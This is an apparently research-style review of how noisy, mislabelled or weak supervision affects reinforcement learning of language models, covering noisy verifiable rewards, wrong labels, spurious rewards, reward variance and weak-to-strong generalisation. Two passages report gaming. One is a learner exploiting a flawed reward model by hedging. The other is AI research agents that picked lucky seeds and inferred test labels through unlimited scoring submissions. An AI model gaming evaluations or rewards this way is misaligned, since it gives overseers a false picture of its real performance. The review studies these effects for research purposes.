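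In the two rows with J at 0.3, wrongly accepting bad responses did more harm than wrongly rejecting good ones, so J does not capture everything. The start of training explains this better than the late-training rates to which Rad and colleagues relate it, since those rates favour the supervisor that never rejects a correct response. On a prompt that the learner gets right 13 per cent of the time, a supervisor that accepts no mistakes rarely accepts anything, so the few responses it accepts get large advantages. In groups of eight, the average gap in advantage between good and bad responses is about 0.75 with this supervisor, compared with 0.60 with the one that accepts most mistakes.

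### Controlled noise on programming problems

Plesner and colleagues varied which results flip together. Each of the sixteen responses in a group faces three unit tests, so the results form a grid of 48 passes and fails. The flips can hit single results, all the results of one response, one test's results for every response, or the whole grid, and they are redrawn every time a problem comes up. With 10 per cent noise, the final scores on the validation problems, graded by executed tests, were:

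| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean reward) | 0.884 (4 runs) | 0.884 (3 runs) |
| The whole group | 0.883 (6 runs) | 0.895 (3 runs) |
| One test, for every response | 0.881 (2 runs) | 0.869 (1 run) |
| One response, on every test | 0.863 (2 runs) | 0.835 (1 run) |
| Each result separately | 0.852 (2 runs) | 0.864 (1 run) |

Every kind of noise in the table changes an average reward of r to 0.1 + 0.8r. Even so, Qwen3 8B lost two to three points when rewards were flipped separately for each response, and almost nothing when the group shared the flips. The lone errors described above are a likely reason for the difference. However, there were few runs, and Plesner and colleagues consider the size of the differences uncertain.

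Their well-known tolerance figures come from whole-group flips, the mildest kind. For Qwen3 8B, averaged over two evaluations late in training, the loss relative to clean training was less than one point at every noise rate tested up to 20 per cent, 1.4 points at 25 per cent, 2.0 points at 30 per cent and 8.4 points at 40 per cent. The confidence intervals are much wider than one point. At 5 per cent noise the interval runs from a loss of 4.3 points to a gain of 2.7, and at 30 per cent from a loss of 4.2 to a gain of 0.2. The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its text, where they write that these results do not establish a general threshold.

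A weak model that scores responses one at a time is unlikely to invert a whole group at once, so the rows for separate flips are probably the better guide to an unstable judge. Real errors may fall between separate flips and whole-group flips. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite a measured correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight responses to the same prompt. They note that the prompt's difficulty may account for some of this correlation.

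Plesner and colleagues also tried to compare false acceptances with false rejections, but their design could not separate the two. In each group of responses, they changed all passes to fails with probability a, and all fails to passes with probability b. If only one of these changes happens, every response gets the same reward and the group provides no learning signal. If both happen, the ranking reverses. With a at 0.3 and b at 0.1, 63 per cent of groups are unchanged, 3 per cent are reversed and 34 per cent have identical rewards. Swapping a and b gives the same percentages. Rad and colleagues could tell the two errors apart because they flipped the reward for each response separately.

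Some scores look like a regularising benefit. GLM4 9B finished 1.1 points higher with 10 per cent whole-group noise than without it. On a stricter measure, where a program must pass all three tests, Qwen3 8B solved 84.1 per cent of problems at the first attempt with 10 per cent noise and 81.4 per cent with clean rewards. But there were only 90 validation problems, so this 2.7-point difference amounts to between two and three problems. The stricter scores also come from two runs per condition, each scored at its best checkpoint. Plesner and colleagues evaluated most of the later noisy runs twice as often as the clean ones, which gave the noisy runs more chances to record a high score.

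Results on a second task are no clearer. On graduate-level science questions, Qwen3 8B's accuracy peaked at 0.600 with clean rewards, 0.604 with 5 per cent noise and 0.603 with 30 per cent. The largest difference amounts to less than one of the 198 questions, and each condition was run only once.

The case that random errors help rests partly on an illustration with the Ackley function, a standard test surface with many shallow dips around one deep minimum. A simple learner searches the surface by sampling points around its current position and moving towards the ones with the best rewards. Over 500 steps from three starting points, learners with exact rewards stayed close to the dips where they began, while some learners with noisy rewards travelled towards the deep minimum. This illustrates better optimisation rather than regularisation, because the noisy learners did better on the function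 they were training on and there was no held-out task. The noise was also added to each score instead of inverting a group, and the surviving records are too incomplete to reproduce the paths.

### Wrong labels

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reach a much harsher conclusion. The errors they study are in the answer key. A program compares the learner's answer with a stored label, and if the label is wrong, the program rejects correct answers every time the problem comes up.

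Zhu and Kang began with a dataset from *Spurious Rewards* (2025), in which Shao and colleagues had labelled mathematics problems with wrong answers produced by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They sampled 20 of these labels and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognise an equivalent form. After a fuller check, they removed 16.4 per cent of the data, which left 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

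They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that had produced the labels. When every label was wrong, it finished 8.5 to 10 points below the same model trained on correct labels, depending on the benchmark, and did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box. The average loss grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10 per cent to 9.8 points at 100 per cent. Zhu and Kang say they observed no "safe" threshold.

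The effects on the learner's behaviour were also the opposite of regularisation. Its responses became 5 to 24 per cent shorter. When it had several attempts at each problem, its score was up to 6.1 points lower than before training. Because the wrong labels were answers it already tended to give, it earned a much higher reward than the learner with correct labels, and training made it more certain of its mistakes.

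Errors made by people had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries and found mistakes in 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher when trained on the corrected examples than when trained on the originals.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, show that the effect of wrong labels also depends on the stage of training. They gave half of 800 mathematics problems wrong labels and tracked the most common answer of the learner, Qwen3-4B-Base, to each problem. Early in training, the share of these answers that were correct rose at about the same rate in both halves, to over 60 per cent. Later, it kept rising in the correctly labelled half, and the other half fell behind.

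Yang and colleagues explain the early improvement by the learner's shared weights. Reinforcing correct reasoning on one problem makes correct reasoning more likely on others, including those with wrong labels. Let ρ be the share of wrong labels, G_c and G_n the average size of the advantages on correctly and wrongly labelled problems, and γ the strength of the carry-over between problems. In their analysis, the correct answer gains on the wrong label when

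γ(1 − ρ)G_c > ρG_n

If the advantages are equally large and γ is 0.5, the correct answer gains as long as fewer than a third of labels are wrong. The formula also suggests why the two halves separate. As the learner masters the correctly labelled problems, more of its groups on them are entirely correct and have zero advantages, so G_c falls while the wrong labels still affect the updates. The same wrong labels can therefore do little harm in a short experiment and a lot in a longer one.

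### Do fixed errors explain the disagreement?

Plesner and colleagues may have reached a different result from Zhu and Kang because they redrew the errors, while Zhu and Kang kept them fixed. A learner that meets a problem 33 times, with a 20 per cent chance of error each time, gets the right ranking about 26 times and the reverse about seven times. If the label is wrong and fixed, the learner gets the wrong ranking all 33 times. Zhu and Kang object to studies of random flips, arguing that the checkers used in practice are deterministic.

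At low error rates, the two findings may not conflict. With 10 per cent whole-group noise, Plesner and colleagues' interval runs from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 1.8, which includes the 1.5-point loss that Zhu and Kang found with 10 per cent wrong labels.

At higher error rates, the harm depends on more than whether errors are fixed, and resampled errors can also do substantial damage. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, a supervisor with a J of 0.7 reduced the learner's gain by 2.2 points out of a possible 8.0, perhaps because the learner saw each problem only twice. Gupta and Joshi describe another study in which separate random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study trained without clipping, and restoring it recovered about six points. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards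 of 40 per cent of questions flipped, compared with 75.9 without noise, while Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with 30 per cent flipped.

The experiments of Yang and colleagues separate the possibilities better, because they used two kinds of wrong label. "Inactive" labels are strings that the learner is very unlikely to write. "Active" labels are wrong answers taken from the learner's current responses, so they change as the learner changes. The inactive labels did less damage, which is the opposite of what we would expect if fixed errors were the whole problem, since inactive labels never change. When 90 per cent of the labels were inactive, and only 80 of the 800 problems had correct labels, the learner's average over six mathematics benchmarks still rose from 24.8 before training to 36.2. It fell to 21.7 when 90 per cent were active.

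The J model accounts for this if J is calculated for each problem instead of averaged over all of them. With an inactive label, the supervisor rejects every response, so J is zero and the learner learns nothing from the problem. With an active label, the supervisor rejects correct answers and accepts a particular wrong one, so J is negative and training makes the learner worse on that problem. Random flips at a rate below 50 per cent leave J positive on every problem.

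| Errors | Redrawn? | J on the affected problems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole groups flip (Plesner and colleagues) | Yes | 1 − 2p, positive below 50% | Loss under 1 point at rates up to 20% |
| Labels the learner never writes (Yang and colleagues) | No | 0 | 24.8 rises to 36.2 with 90% wrong |
| Labels from the learner's current mistakes (Yang and colleagues) | Yes | Negative | 24.8 falls to 21.7 with 90% wrong |
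| Labels from the starting model's mistakes (Zhu and Kang) | No | Negative | 8.5 to 10 points below clean training with 100% wrong |

The sign of J matches the results better than whether the errors are redrawn. It does not fully explain them, because these experiments differ in task, model and length of training, and because learning carries over between problems, which the J model leaves out. But it does suggest measuring J on each problem as well as on average. Two judges could both have an average J of 0.6, one with a J near 0.6 on every problem and the other with a J of 1 on four-fifths of them and −1 on the rest. Only the first behaves like a source of random noise, and a judge with persistent errors could easily resemble the second. Errors that depend on the content of a response are worse still, and *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) finds that they can stall or destroy training.

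Standard regularisers do not reliably repair the damage either. When half the labels were active and wrong, Yang and colleagues found that label smoothing lowered the average mathematics score from 35.5 to 35.1, while a penalty on overconfident outputs raised it to 36.6. With inactive labels, both methods raised the score by about two points.

### Rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, the paper that supplied Zhu and Kang's dataset, Shao and colleagues rewarded models for reasons unrelated to whether the answer was right. In one condition, they decided each response's reward by a fair coin toss, which produced large gains in the Qwen-Math models but not in several other model families. According to Zhu and Kang, training on labels that were meant to be entirely wrong also raised accuracy by up to 24 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The resulting accuracy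 was within five points of that achieved by training on correct labels.

A coin-toss reward has a J of zero. Every response has an average advantage of zero, so the J model predicts no systematic change. One explanation for the gains is clipping. Because the upper clip is proportional, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 when ε is 0.2, while a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Random upward updates therefore add more probability to tokens that were already likely. If the model learned good ways of solving mathematics problems in pretraining but uses them inconsistently, reinforcing them could raise its score without teaching it anything new.

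Another possible explanation is that the Qwen-Math models had seen MATH-500 during pretraining, and random rewards only made them reproduce memorised answers more reliably. If so, MATH-500 was not a held-out test for them.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both accounts. They prove a limit on how much clipping can bias an update under random rewards, and conclude that the bias is too small to provide a meaningful learning signal. Clipping instead lowers the entropy of the learner's outputs, meaning that the learner spreads its probability over fewer responses. A common approximation misses this effect because it leaves out clipping. It estimates the change in entropy from how strongly the rewards favour likely responses, and since random rewards don't favour them at all, it predicts no change.

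Lower entropy does not guarantee better answers, since a learner can become more certain of wrong ones. Chen and colleagues also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which is evidence that contamination of Qwen-Math is not the sole cause. They propose instead that the gains depend on how the random rewards happen to be distributed between correct and incorrect responses. They also cite Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards do not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes harm it. Oertell's group attributed the reported gains to the training algorithm and the way the models were evaluated.

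Zhu and Kang's correction undermines only the result for supposedly wrong labels, many of which were right. They also trained a learner on random numbers as labels, and its scores fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it had started. This drop does not refute the gains from coin-toss rewards. A coin toss rewards half of all responses, whatever they contain, while a random label fails nearly all of them and gives a very large advantage to the occasional wrong answer that happens to match.

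On programming tasks, rewards no more informative than coin tosses helped very little. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, training with the supervisor whose J was zero raised Qwen2.5-3B from 12.8 to 13.4 per cent. Plesner and colleagues' runs with 50 per cent noise began at 0.487, reached an average peak of 0.599 and ended at an average of 0.355, with very large differences between runs. The penalty for badly formatted responses, which the noise did not affect, probably contributed to the temporary rise.

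The gains from spurious rewards are relative to the untrained model. The regularisation claim needs a gain relative to a learner trained with better rewards, which no spurious reward has produced. The gains are therefore not evidence that the quality of a supervisor hardly matters, or that noise is good for a learner, though they are sometimes taken that way. They do expose a weakness in many experiments with small judges. If a learner can improve under random rewards, its improvement under a weak judge does not show that it learned anything from the judge. An experimenter can check by training another copy of the learner with random rewards, given at the judge's own acceptance rate, and counting only the improvement under the judge that exceeds this copy's.

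## Whether a less accurate reward model can teach better

The strongest published case for weak supervision as a regulariser involves trained reward models rather than random errors. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from people's judgements and then supervises the learner. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reported that moderately accurate reward models produced better learners than highly accurate ones.

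### The accuracy paradox

The learners had to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions, using passages supplied with each question. The data came from *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023). Annotators for that paper checked answers written by T5-large, an early Google language model, for three kinds of fault: irrelevant or incoherent text, wrong or unverifiable facts, and missing information.

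Chen and colleagues trained reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, and stopped training at different points to get supervisors of different accuracy. All the reward models used Longformer, an architecture for long texts. Three other reward models served as evaluators.

| Task | Training steps | Accuracy of supervisors | Accuracy of evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2 to 2,852 | 0.49 to 0.69 | 0.696 |
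| Factuality | 2 to 1,256 | 0.64 to 0.77 | 0.778 |
| Completeness | 30 to 5,730 | 0.44 to 0.70 | 0.709 |

The learners were T5-small, T5-base and T5-large. They trained with PPO, which predates GRPO and compares each reward with a second network's prediction instead of a group's mean. Training included a KL penalty, and a run stopped if the learner's KL divergence from its starting model exceeded 20.

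In all nine combinations of learner and task, the learner performed best when trained with a moderately accurate reward model. Chen and colleagues conclude that very accurate reward models can make learners overfit, while moderately accurate ones keep training stable and help learners generalise, which is almost exactly the regularisation claim.

### Problems with the overfitting explanation

Chen and colleagues do not report how each learner performed on training prompts compared with new ones, so their experiment does not measure overfitting. They do report how far the learners moved from their starting models, measured by KL divergence. If moderate accuracy worked by restraining the learner, the best learners should have moved less than those trained with the most accurate reward model. They did on relevance, but on factuality and completeness their average KL divergence was higher.

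The evaluators are poor reference rewards because they are wrong on 22 to 30 per cent of test cases, barely less often than the best supervisors. Their errors do not necessarily favour learners trained by moderately accurate supervisors. If the evaluators learned from the same annotations as the supervisors, the most accurate supervisor probably shared the most quirks with them, which should have raised its learner's scores. But small differences between learners' scores are weak evidence when the evaluator is wrong this often.

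The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. After two training steps a reward model has learned almost nothing, so the 0.64 at the bottom of the factuality range probably comes from favouring the more common label. A supervisor that does this has a J near zero. The factuality range would then run from an uninformative supervisor to one that is 13 points more accurate.

Chance could have produced much of the pattern. Chen and colleagues used one random seed, plotted performance against reward-model accuracy and training steps, and picked out the peaks. If ten reward models taught equally well and their learners differed only by chance, the most accurate model would come first one time in ten. The probability that it never came first in nine independent comparisons would be 0.9⁹, or 39 per cent. The actual comparisons were not independent, because learners of different sizes shared reward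 models, which makes a consistent result even more likely to arise by chance.

Training a reward model for longer changes its accuracy, but it usually also pushes the scores of good and bad responses further apart. Chen and colleagues rescaled the rewards during training, but this does not equalise how well a reward model separates the responses to each prompt. They also tested only one reward-model architecture and did not vary its size, so their result is not evidence about small supervisors.

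### Reward variance

A rival explanation comes from Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They define accuracy as the share of response pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the reference reward. Accuracy therefore ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Reward variance measures those gaps. For a prompt x and a learner π, it is

Var[r(x, y)] = ½ · E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²]

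where y and y′ are two responses drawn independently from the learner. The variance depends on the learner as well as the reward model. A reward model that separates one learner's responses clearly may give nearly the same score to everything another learner writes.

Low reward variance slows training because it gives the learner little indication of how to change. In the simplified learner described earlier, a response's logit grows at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. If the likely responses have nearly the same reward, their advantages are close to zero. An unlikely response might have a large advantage, but its low probability keeps the product small. Small changes to the learner then barely affect its average reward, which is what Razin and colleagues mean by a flat objective.

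They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance at the start of training. Reducing V by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. The result holds for both the reward used in training and the reference reward. The difficult part of the proof is showing that a gradient that starts small cannot grow quickly, which is true because low variance also limits how fast the gradient changes.

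A further theorem shows that, for any starting learner, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes improvement arbitrarily slow and another that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly but makes improvement fast. The inaccurate model in the proof gives a reward of 1 to one good response and small rewards, in the wrong order, to all the others, so nearly all its mistakes are about responses that the learner is abandoning anyway. The theorem shows that accuracy is not enough for fast improvement, but it does not show that inaccuracy helps. Razin and colleagues also prove that, at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models produce fast improvement and others produce slow improvement.

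### Two reward models compared

Suppose a learner gives four responses to a prompt, each with a probability of 25 per cent, and two reward models score them:

| Response | Reference reward | Flat model | Spread model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1.0 | 0.53 | 1.0 |
| Good | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.3 |
| Fair | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.5 |
| Poor | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The flat model ranks all six pairs correctly. The spread model puts the fair response above the good one, so its accuracy is five out of six, or 83 per cent. But its reward variance is 0.1325, about a thousand times the flat model's 0.000125.

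With four equally likely responses, the probability of each one initially changes at a rate equal to one sixteenth of its advantage. The excellent response has an advantage of 0.015 under the flat model and 0.55 under the spread model. Together, the changes to all four responses raise the average reference reward at a rate of 0.001 under the flat model and 0.03 under the spread model, so the reward initially rises 30 times faster under the less accurate model.

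GRPO removes this benefit because it divides by the standard deviation of each group. For a group containing each response once, the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 under the flat model, and +1.51, −0.41, +0.14 and −1.24 under the spread model. With GRPO, the reference reward rises about 9 per cent faster under the flat model because that model is more accurate.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for this division. Reward variance also limits how sharply a prompt's objective can curve, so the algorithm can safely take larger steps where the variance is low. Low variance is therefore a bigger obstacle for algorithms that use raw differences in reward than for GRPO. But if two equally good responses score 0.501 and 0.499, normalising turns that meaningless difference into a clear preference.

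### Experiments with reward variance

Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B, using a strong reward model, ArmoRM, as the reference reward. They trained five other reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying the share of training prompts that came with pairs of the learner's own responses rather than pairs from the existing UltraFeedback dataset. They made a sixth by multiplying ArmoRM's rewards by 0.001 on half the prompts, which left it perfectly accurate but gave all responses to any one of those prompts nearly the same reward. They put all the reward models on a common overall scale before comparing them.

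| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on learner's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% learner's responses | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Accurate but flat | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The learner improved much more slowly with the flat model than with less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, one of the trained reward models raised the reference reward faster than ArmoRM did. Across the six reward models other than ArmoRM, the correlation between variance and the gain in reference reward after one epoch was 0.83. The correlation between accuracy and that gain was −0.28 when accuracy was measured on the learner's responses and −0.51 when it was measured on UltraFeedback's.

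These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The flat model is artificial, and its learner received almost no signal on half the prompts. The training algorithm, RLOO, also differs from GRPO in that it does not divide by the standard deviation. Among the five trained reward models, variance and accuracy on the learner's responses fall together down the table, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The reward model with the lowest accuracy on UltraFeedback is the best of the five at ranking the learner's own responses, so someone who checked only the UltraFeedback column could easily conclude that a less accurate supervisor teaches better.

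The link with variance also weakened when Razin and colleagues changed the set-up. They tested four variants with a smaller learner, some of which also changed the reference reward, the learner's earlier training or the way of scaling rewards. The correlation between variance and the reference gain ranged from 0.26 to 0.41 in these variants.

Razin and colleagues also tested four publicly available reward models. The one that best taught a learner based on Llama-3.2-1B scored only 74.5 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. It raised the reference reward by 0.320, compared with 0.278 for a reward model that scored 90.9. On the prompts used for training, however, the lower-scoring model was just as accurate on the learner's responses and more accurate on UltraFeedback's. When they trained this learner with GRPO instead, all four reward models produced similar gains, between 0.274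 and 0.290.

The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest variance and produced the largest increase in its own reward for every learner. But for a learner based on Pythia-1B, it produced the smallest increase in the reference reward, 0.108, while the largest was 0.176. High variance makes a learner change quickly, but the reward model's accuracy still affects how much the reference reward rises.

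### Regularisation or easier optimisation?

The results of Razin and colleagues suggest that their high-variance reward models helped by making optimisation easier. The advantage came early in training. With longer training, the reference reward levelled off sooner under these imperfect reward models than under ArmoRM, and sometimes fell. The benefit of a regulariser would more likely appear late, once a learner without it had begun to overfit.

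Rewards on training and test prompts were also nearly identical, so there was little overfitting to the training prompts for a regulariser to prevent. Shang and colleagues also found nearly identical gains on training and test prompts in their experiments. When learners reached the same reference reward, those trained with more accurate reward models had usually moved less from their starting models. A comparison at equal KL divergence would therefore tend to favour the more accurate reward models, which is the opposite of what we would expect if weak reward models regularised learning.

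Initial reward variance does not fully explain the speed of learning either. In the earlier example from Shang and colleagues' analysis, the supervisor that wrongly gave the mediocre answer zero sped up learning, even though its rewards had a lower initial variance (0.0099) than the correct rewards (0.0314). The correct rewards vary more because they score the mediocre answer above the bad ones, and this difference draws the learner towards the mediocre answer.

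Reward variance might explain part of the accuracy paradox, but Chen and colleagues' figures are not enough to show whether it does. The best reward models gave more varied rewards than the most accurate ones on relevance and completeness, but less varied rewards on factuality. The figures also summarise rewards over a whole training run, whereas the theorem concerns differences in reward between responses to the same prompt.

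### Later tests

Nobody appears to have repeated the original experiment with more seeds and a better reference reward. Later studies with larger learners do not support the idea that moderately accurate reward models teach best. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train an 8B learner with each of 17 reward models. Among the weaker reward models, those that scored higher on the benchmark tended to produce better learners. Learner quality then levelled off, and was similar for reward models scoring between 49.8 and 68.5.

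Some of the highest-scoring reward models did produce poor learners, but Malik and colleagues trace this to a mismatch rather than to the accuracy paradox. Performance fell sharply when the reward model and the learner came from different model lineages, or when the reward model had trained on different kinds of prompts. The same benchmark predicted performance well when the reward model only had to pick the best of 16 finished responses, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. Accuracy seems to matter less in training partly because the learner keeps producing new responses, and a benchmark score may not predict how well the reward model judges them.

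Other studies suggest that how well a reward model's accuracy predicts learner performance depends heavily on how accuracy is measured. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes GRPO training with 17 reward models. Accuracy on one multilingual benchmark explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in learner performance, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60 per cent. In *R-Align* (2026), the reward models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Verdict accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37 with learner performance, but a score that also required sound reasoning had a correlation of 0.95. The verdict accuracies all lay between 73 and 76 per cent, so there was little variation to correlate with learner performance.

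Shang and colleagues tested 13 reward models with four learners. Even after they adjusted ranking accuracy to ignore errors that should be harmless, its correlation with the learner's gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. No single measure of accuracy yet reliably predicts which reward model will teach best.

### Deliberately coarser rewards

The closest evidence for a regularising effect comes from making a reward model's scores coarser. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discretizing Reward Models* that variance in the scores helps only when it separates responses of different quality. Many reward models also separate equally good responses, and a learner can exploit these arbitrary preferences. For example, Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah are both correct answers to a question asking for a 2019 Wimbledon winner, since Farah won the men's doubles. One popular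 reward model scores them −1.3 and −19.3, which puts Farah below a player who won nothing there that year.

As a remedy, they run the reward model four times with a random 2 per cent of its internal units switched off, to estimate how uncertain each score is. They then group responses whose scores are probably close, and use each group's rank as the reward. The method loses some real distinctions. For one reward model, the share of good responses that clearly outscored bad ones fell from 97.0 to 82.6 per cent, but the share of equally good or equally bad pairs that it treated as equal rose from 41.4 to 78.5 per cent.

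To test the effect on training, Viswanathan and colleagues built a reward model with a known flaw. Four-fifths of its training pairs rewarded following instructions, and the rest rewarded hedging words such as "possibly". A learner trained on the raw scores improved at first, then hedged more and more and got worse at the task. A learner trained on grouped scores hedged less and kept its performance. Limiting extreme scores instead of grouping them worked very badly, so discarding information does not help by itself.

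They then tried the method with four public reward models, making 24 comparisons with three seeds each. Grouping the scores raised performance by more than one standard deviation in ten comparisons, and they found no significant losses. This test is lenient because the results varied so much. In one comparison, average accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from 51.6 to 33.4, but a failed run made the standard deviation so large that the drop did not count as significant. In another, grouping raised accuracy from 39.5 to 45.9, still below the learner's 47.2 before training, so it only limited the damage from a bad reward.

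The hedging experiment comes close to the definition of regularisation, since the learner gives up the reward that the raw scores give for hedging and does better at the task. But the supervisor is the same reward model with an added estimate of its own uncertainty, not a weaker model, and it makes training about 15 per cent slower. A smaller or half-trained reward model would also lose distinctions, but not necessarily the meaningless ones. It might first lose the distinction between right and wrong answers and still prefer hedging, because hedging is easier to detect.

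## How a student can exceed a weak supervisor

A strong model (the student) trained only on labels from a weaker model can become more accurate than the weaker model. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation. It does not by itself show that weak supervisors regularise learning, because for that the student would have to outperform a copy of itself trained with a stronger supervisor.

### The performance gap

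Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set up the standard experiment at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label fresh examples. They then fine-tuned one copy of a large model on those weak labels and another copy on correct labels. The second copy sets the ceiling, and the measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

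PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 72 and the ceiling 80, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 12/20, or 0.6. A student that merely copied its supervisor would have a PGR of 0. The student here beats its supervisor by 12 points, but training on weak labels still leaves it 8 points below the ceiling. Only a PGR above 1, where the student scores higher than the ceiling, could support the regularisation claim.

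On 22 language classification tasks, the PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 0.4 when the supervisor and student were closer in size. Results were worst on reward modelling, where the student predicted which of several ChatGPT responses people preferred. The PGR there was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2. Reward modelling is the task closest to reward supervision, but Burns and colleagues did not train a learner with the resulting reward models.

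Their explanation for the gains is that a large pretrained model already knows much of what the task requires, and the weak labels mainly indicate which task to do. Yao and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They tested hundreds of checkpoints from language model pretraining and found that the ability to exceed a weak supervisor emerges abruptly as pretraining progresses.

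### Keeping the supervisor's errors out

The training objective does not reward the student for improving on the supervisor's labels. With unlimited data, a student that fit them perfectly would reproduce the supervisor's mistakes, and the PGR would be zero. Burns and colleagues saw early signs of this when the supervisor was much smaller than the student. The student's accuracy on the true labels often rose at first, then fell before it had gone through the data once.

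Stopping training at the best point, rather than continuing to the end, raised the PGR by 15 percentage points on the language tasks and by about 5 on reward modelling. Finding that point took correct labels, which a developer who depends on a weak supervisor would not have. Stopping when the student best matched the weak labels gave only about a third of the gain on the language tasks.

A method that needs no correct labels is the confidence loss, which also trains the student towards its own predictions. In effect, the target becomes

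(1 − α) · weak label + α · student's own answer, rounded to yes or no

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student leans towards "yes", and α is 0.75. The target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83, so training favours the student's answer over the supervisor's. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. In a replication by EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, a confidence loss was the only variant that showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

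The best recent result comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The agents worked with a 0.5B supervisor, a 4B student and a dataset of preferences between chat responses. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. One of their methods estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong and corrects it using the student's own predictions. Another keeps only the half of the labels that best fit the student's internal representation of the data.

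The 0.97 figure is probably too high, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some used this to select lucky random seeds or work out the test labels. The best method also worked on new datasets in mathematics and programming, but another worked only in mathematics. When Wen and colleagues tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise.

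*Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether each weak label is correct, and discards the labels it does not trust. Students trained on the remaining labels matched students trained on correct labels, and in a few cases beat them. Because the filter works by removing the supervisor's errors, those errors are unlikely to explain the students' performance.

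In weak-to-strong training, the student must avoid fitting the supervisor's errors, and the regularisation comes from early stopping, the confidence loss or some other restraint on the student. The regularisation claim is instead that these errors stop the learner from fitting too closely.

### Gain as disagreement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove how much a restrained student gains. Picture each model as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to the average squared difference between the models' predictions. The student can reach only some of the points. Training on weak labels takes it to the reachable point nearest the supervisor. If the reachable set is convex (a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it) and contains the truth, then

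error of student ≤ error of supervisor − misfit

where misfit is the squared distance between the student and the supervisor. The proof is a version of Pythagoras's theorem. At the nearest point of a convex set, the lines to the supervisor and to the truth meet at a right angle or wider, so the two shorter squared distances cannot add up to more than the longest.

For example, suppose the truth is at (0, 0), the supervisor is at (1, 2), and the student can reach only the horizontal axis. Measuring error as squared distance, the supervisor's error is 1² + 2² = 5. The point on the axis nearest the supervisor is (1, 0), so the student's error is 1 and the misfit between student and supervisor is 4. The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by exactly the misfit, because the student cannot represent the vertical part of the supervisor's error.

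The theorem assumes squared loss, a convex set of functions the student can learn, a true function within that set, and enough data for the student to find the function in the set nearest to the supervisor's. Training only the last linear layer of a network satisfies the convexity condition, but fine-tuning a whole language model does not. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for limited data and a true function slightly outside the set, with extra error terms that shrink as the data grow and the true function gets closer to the set. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification, with KL divergence as the measure of misfit.

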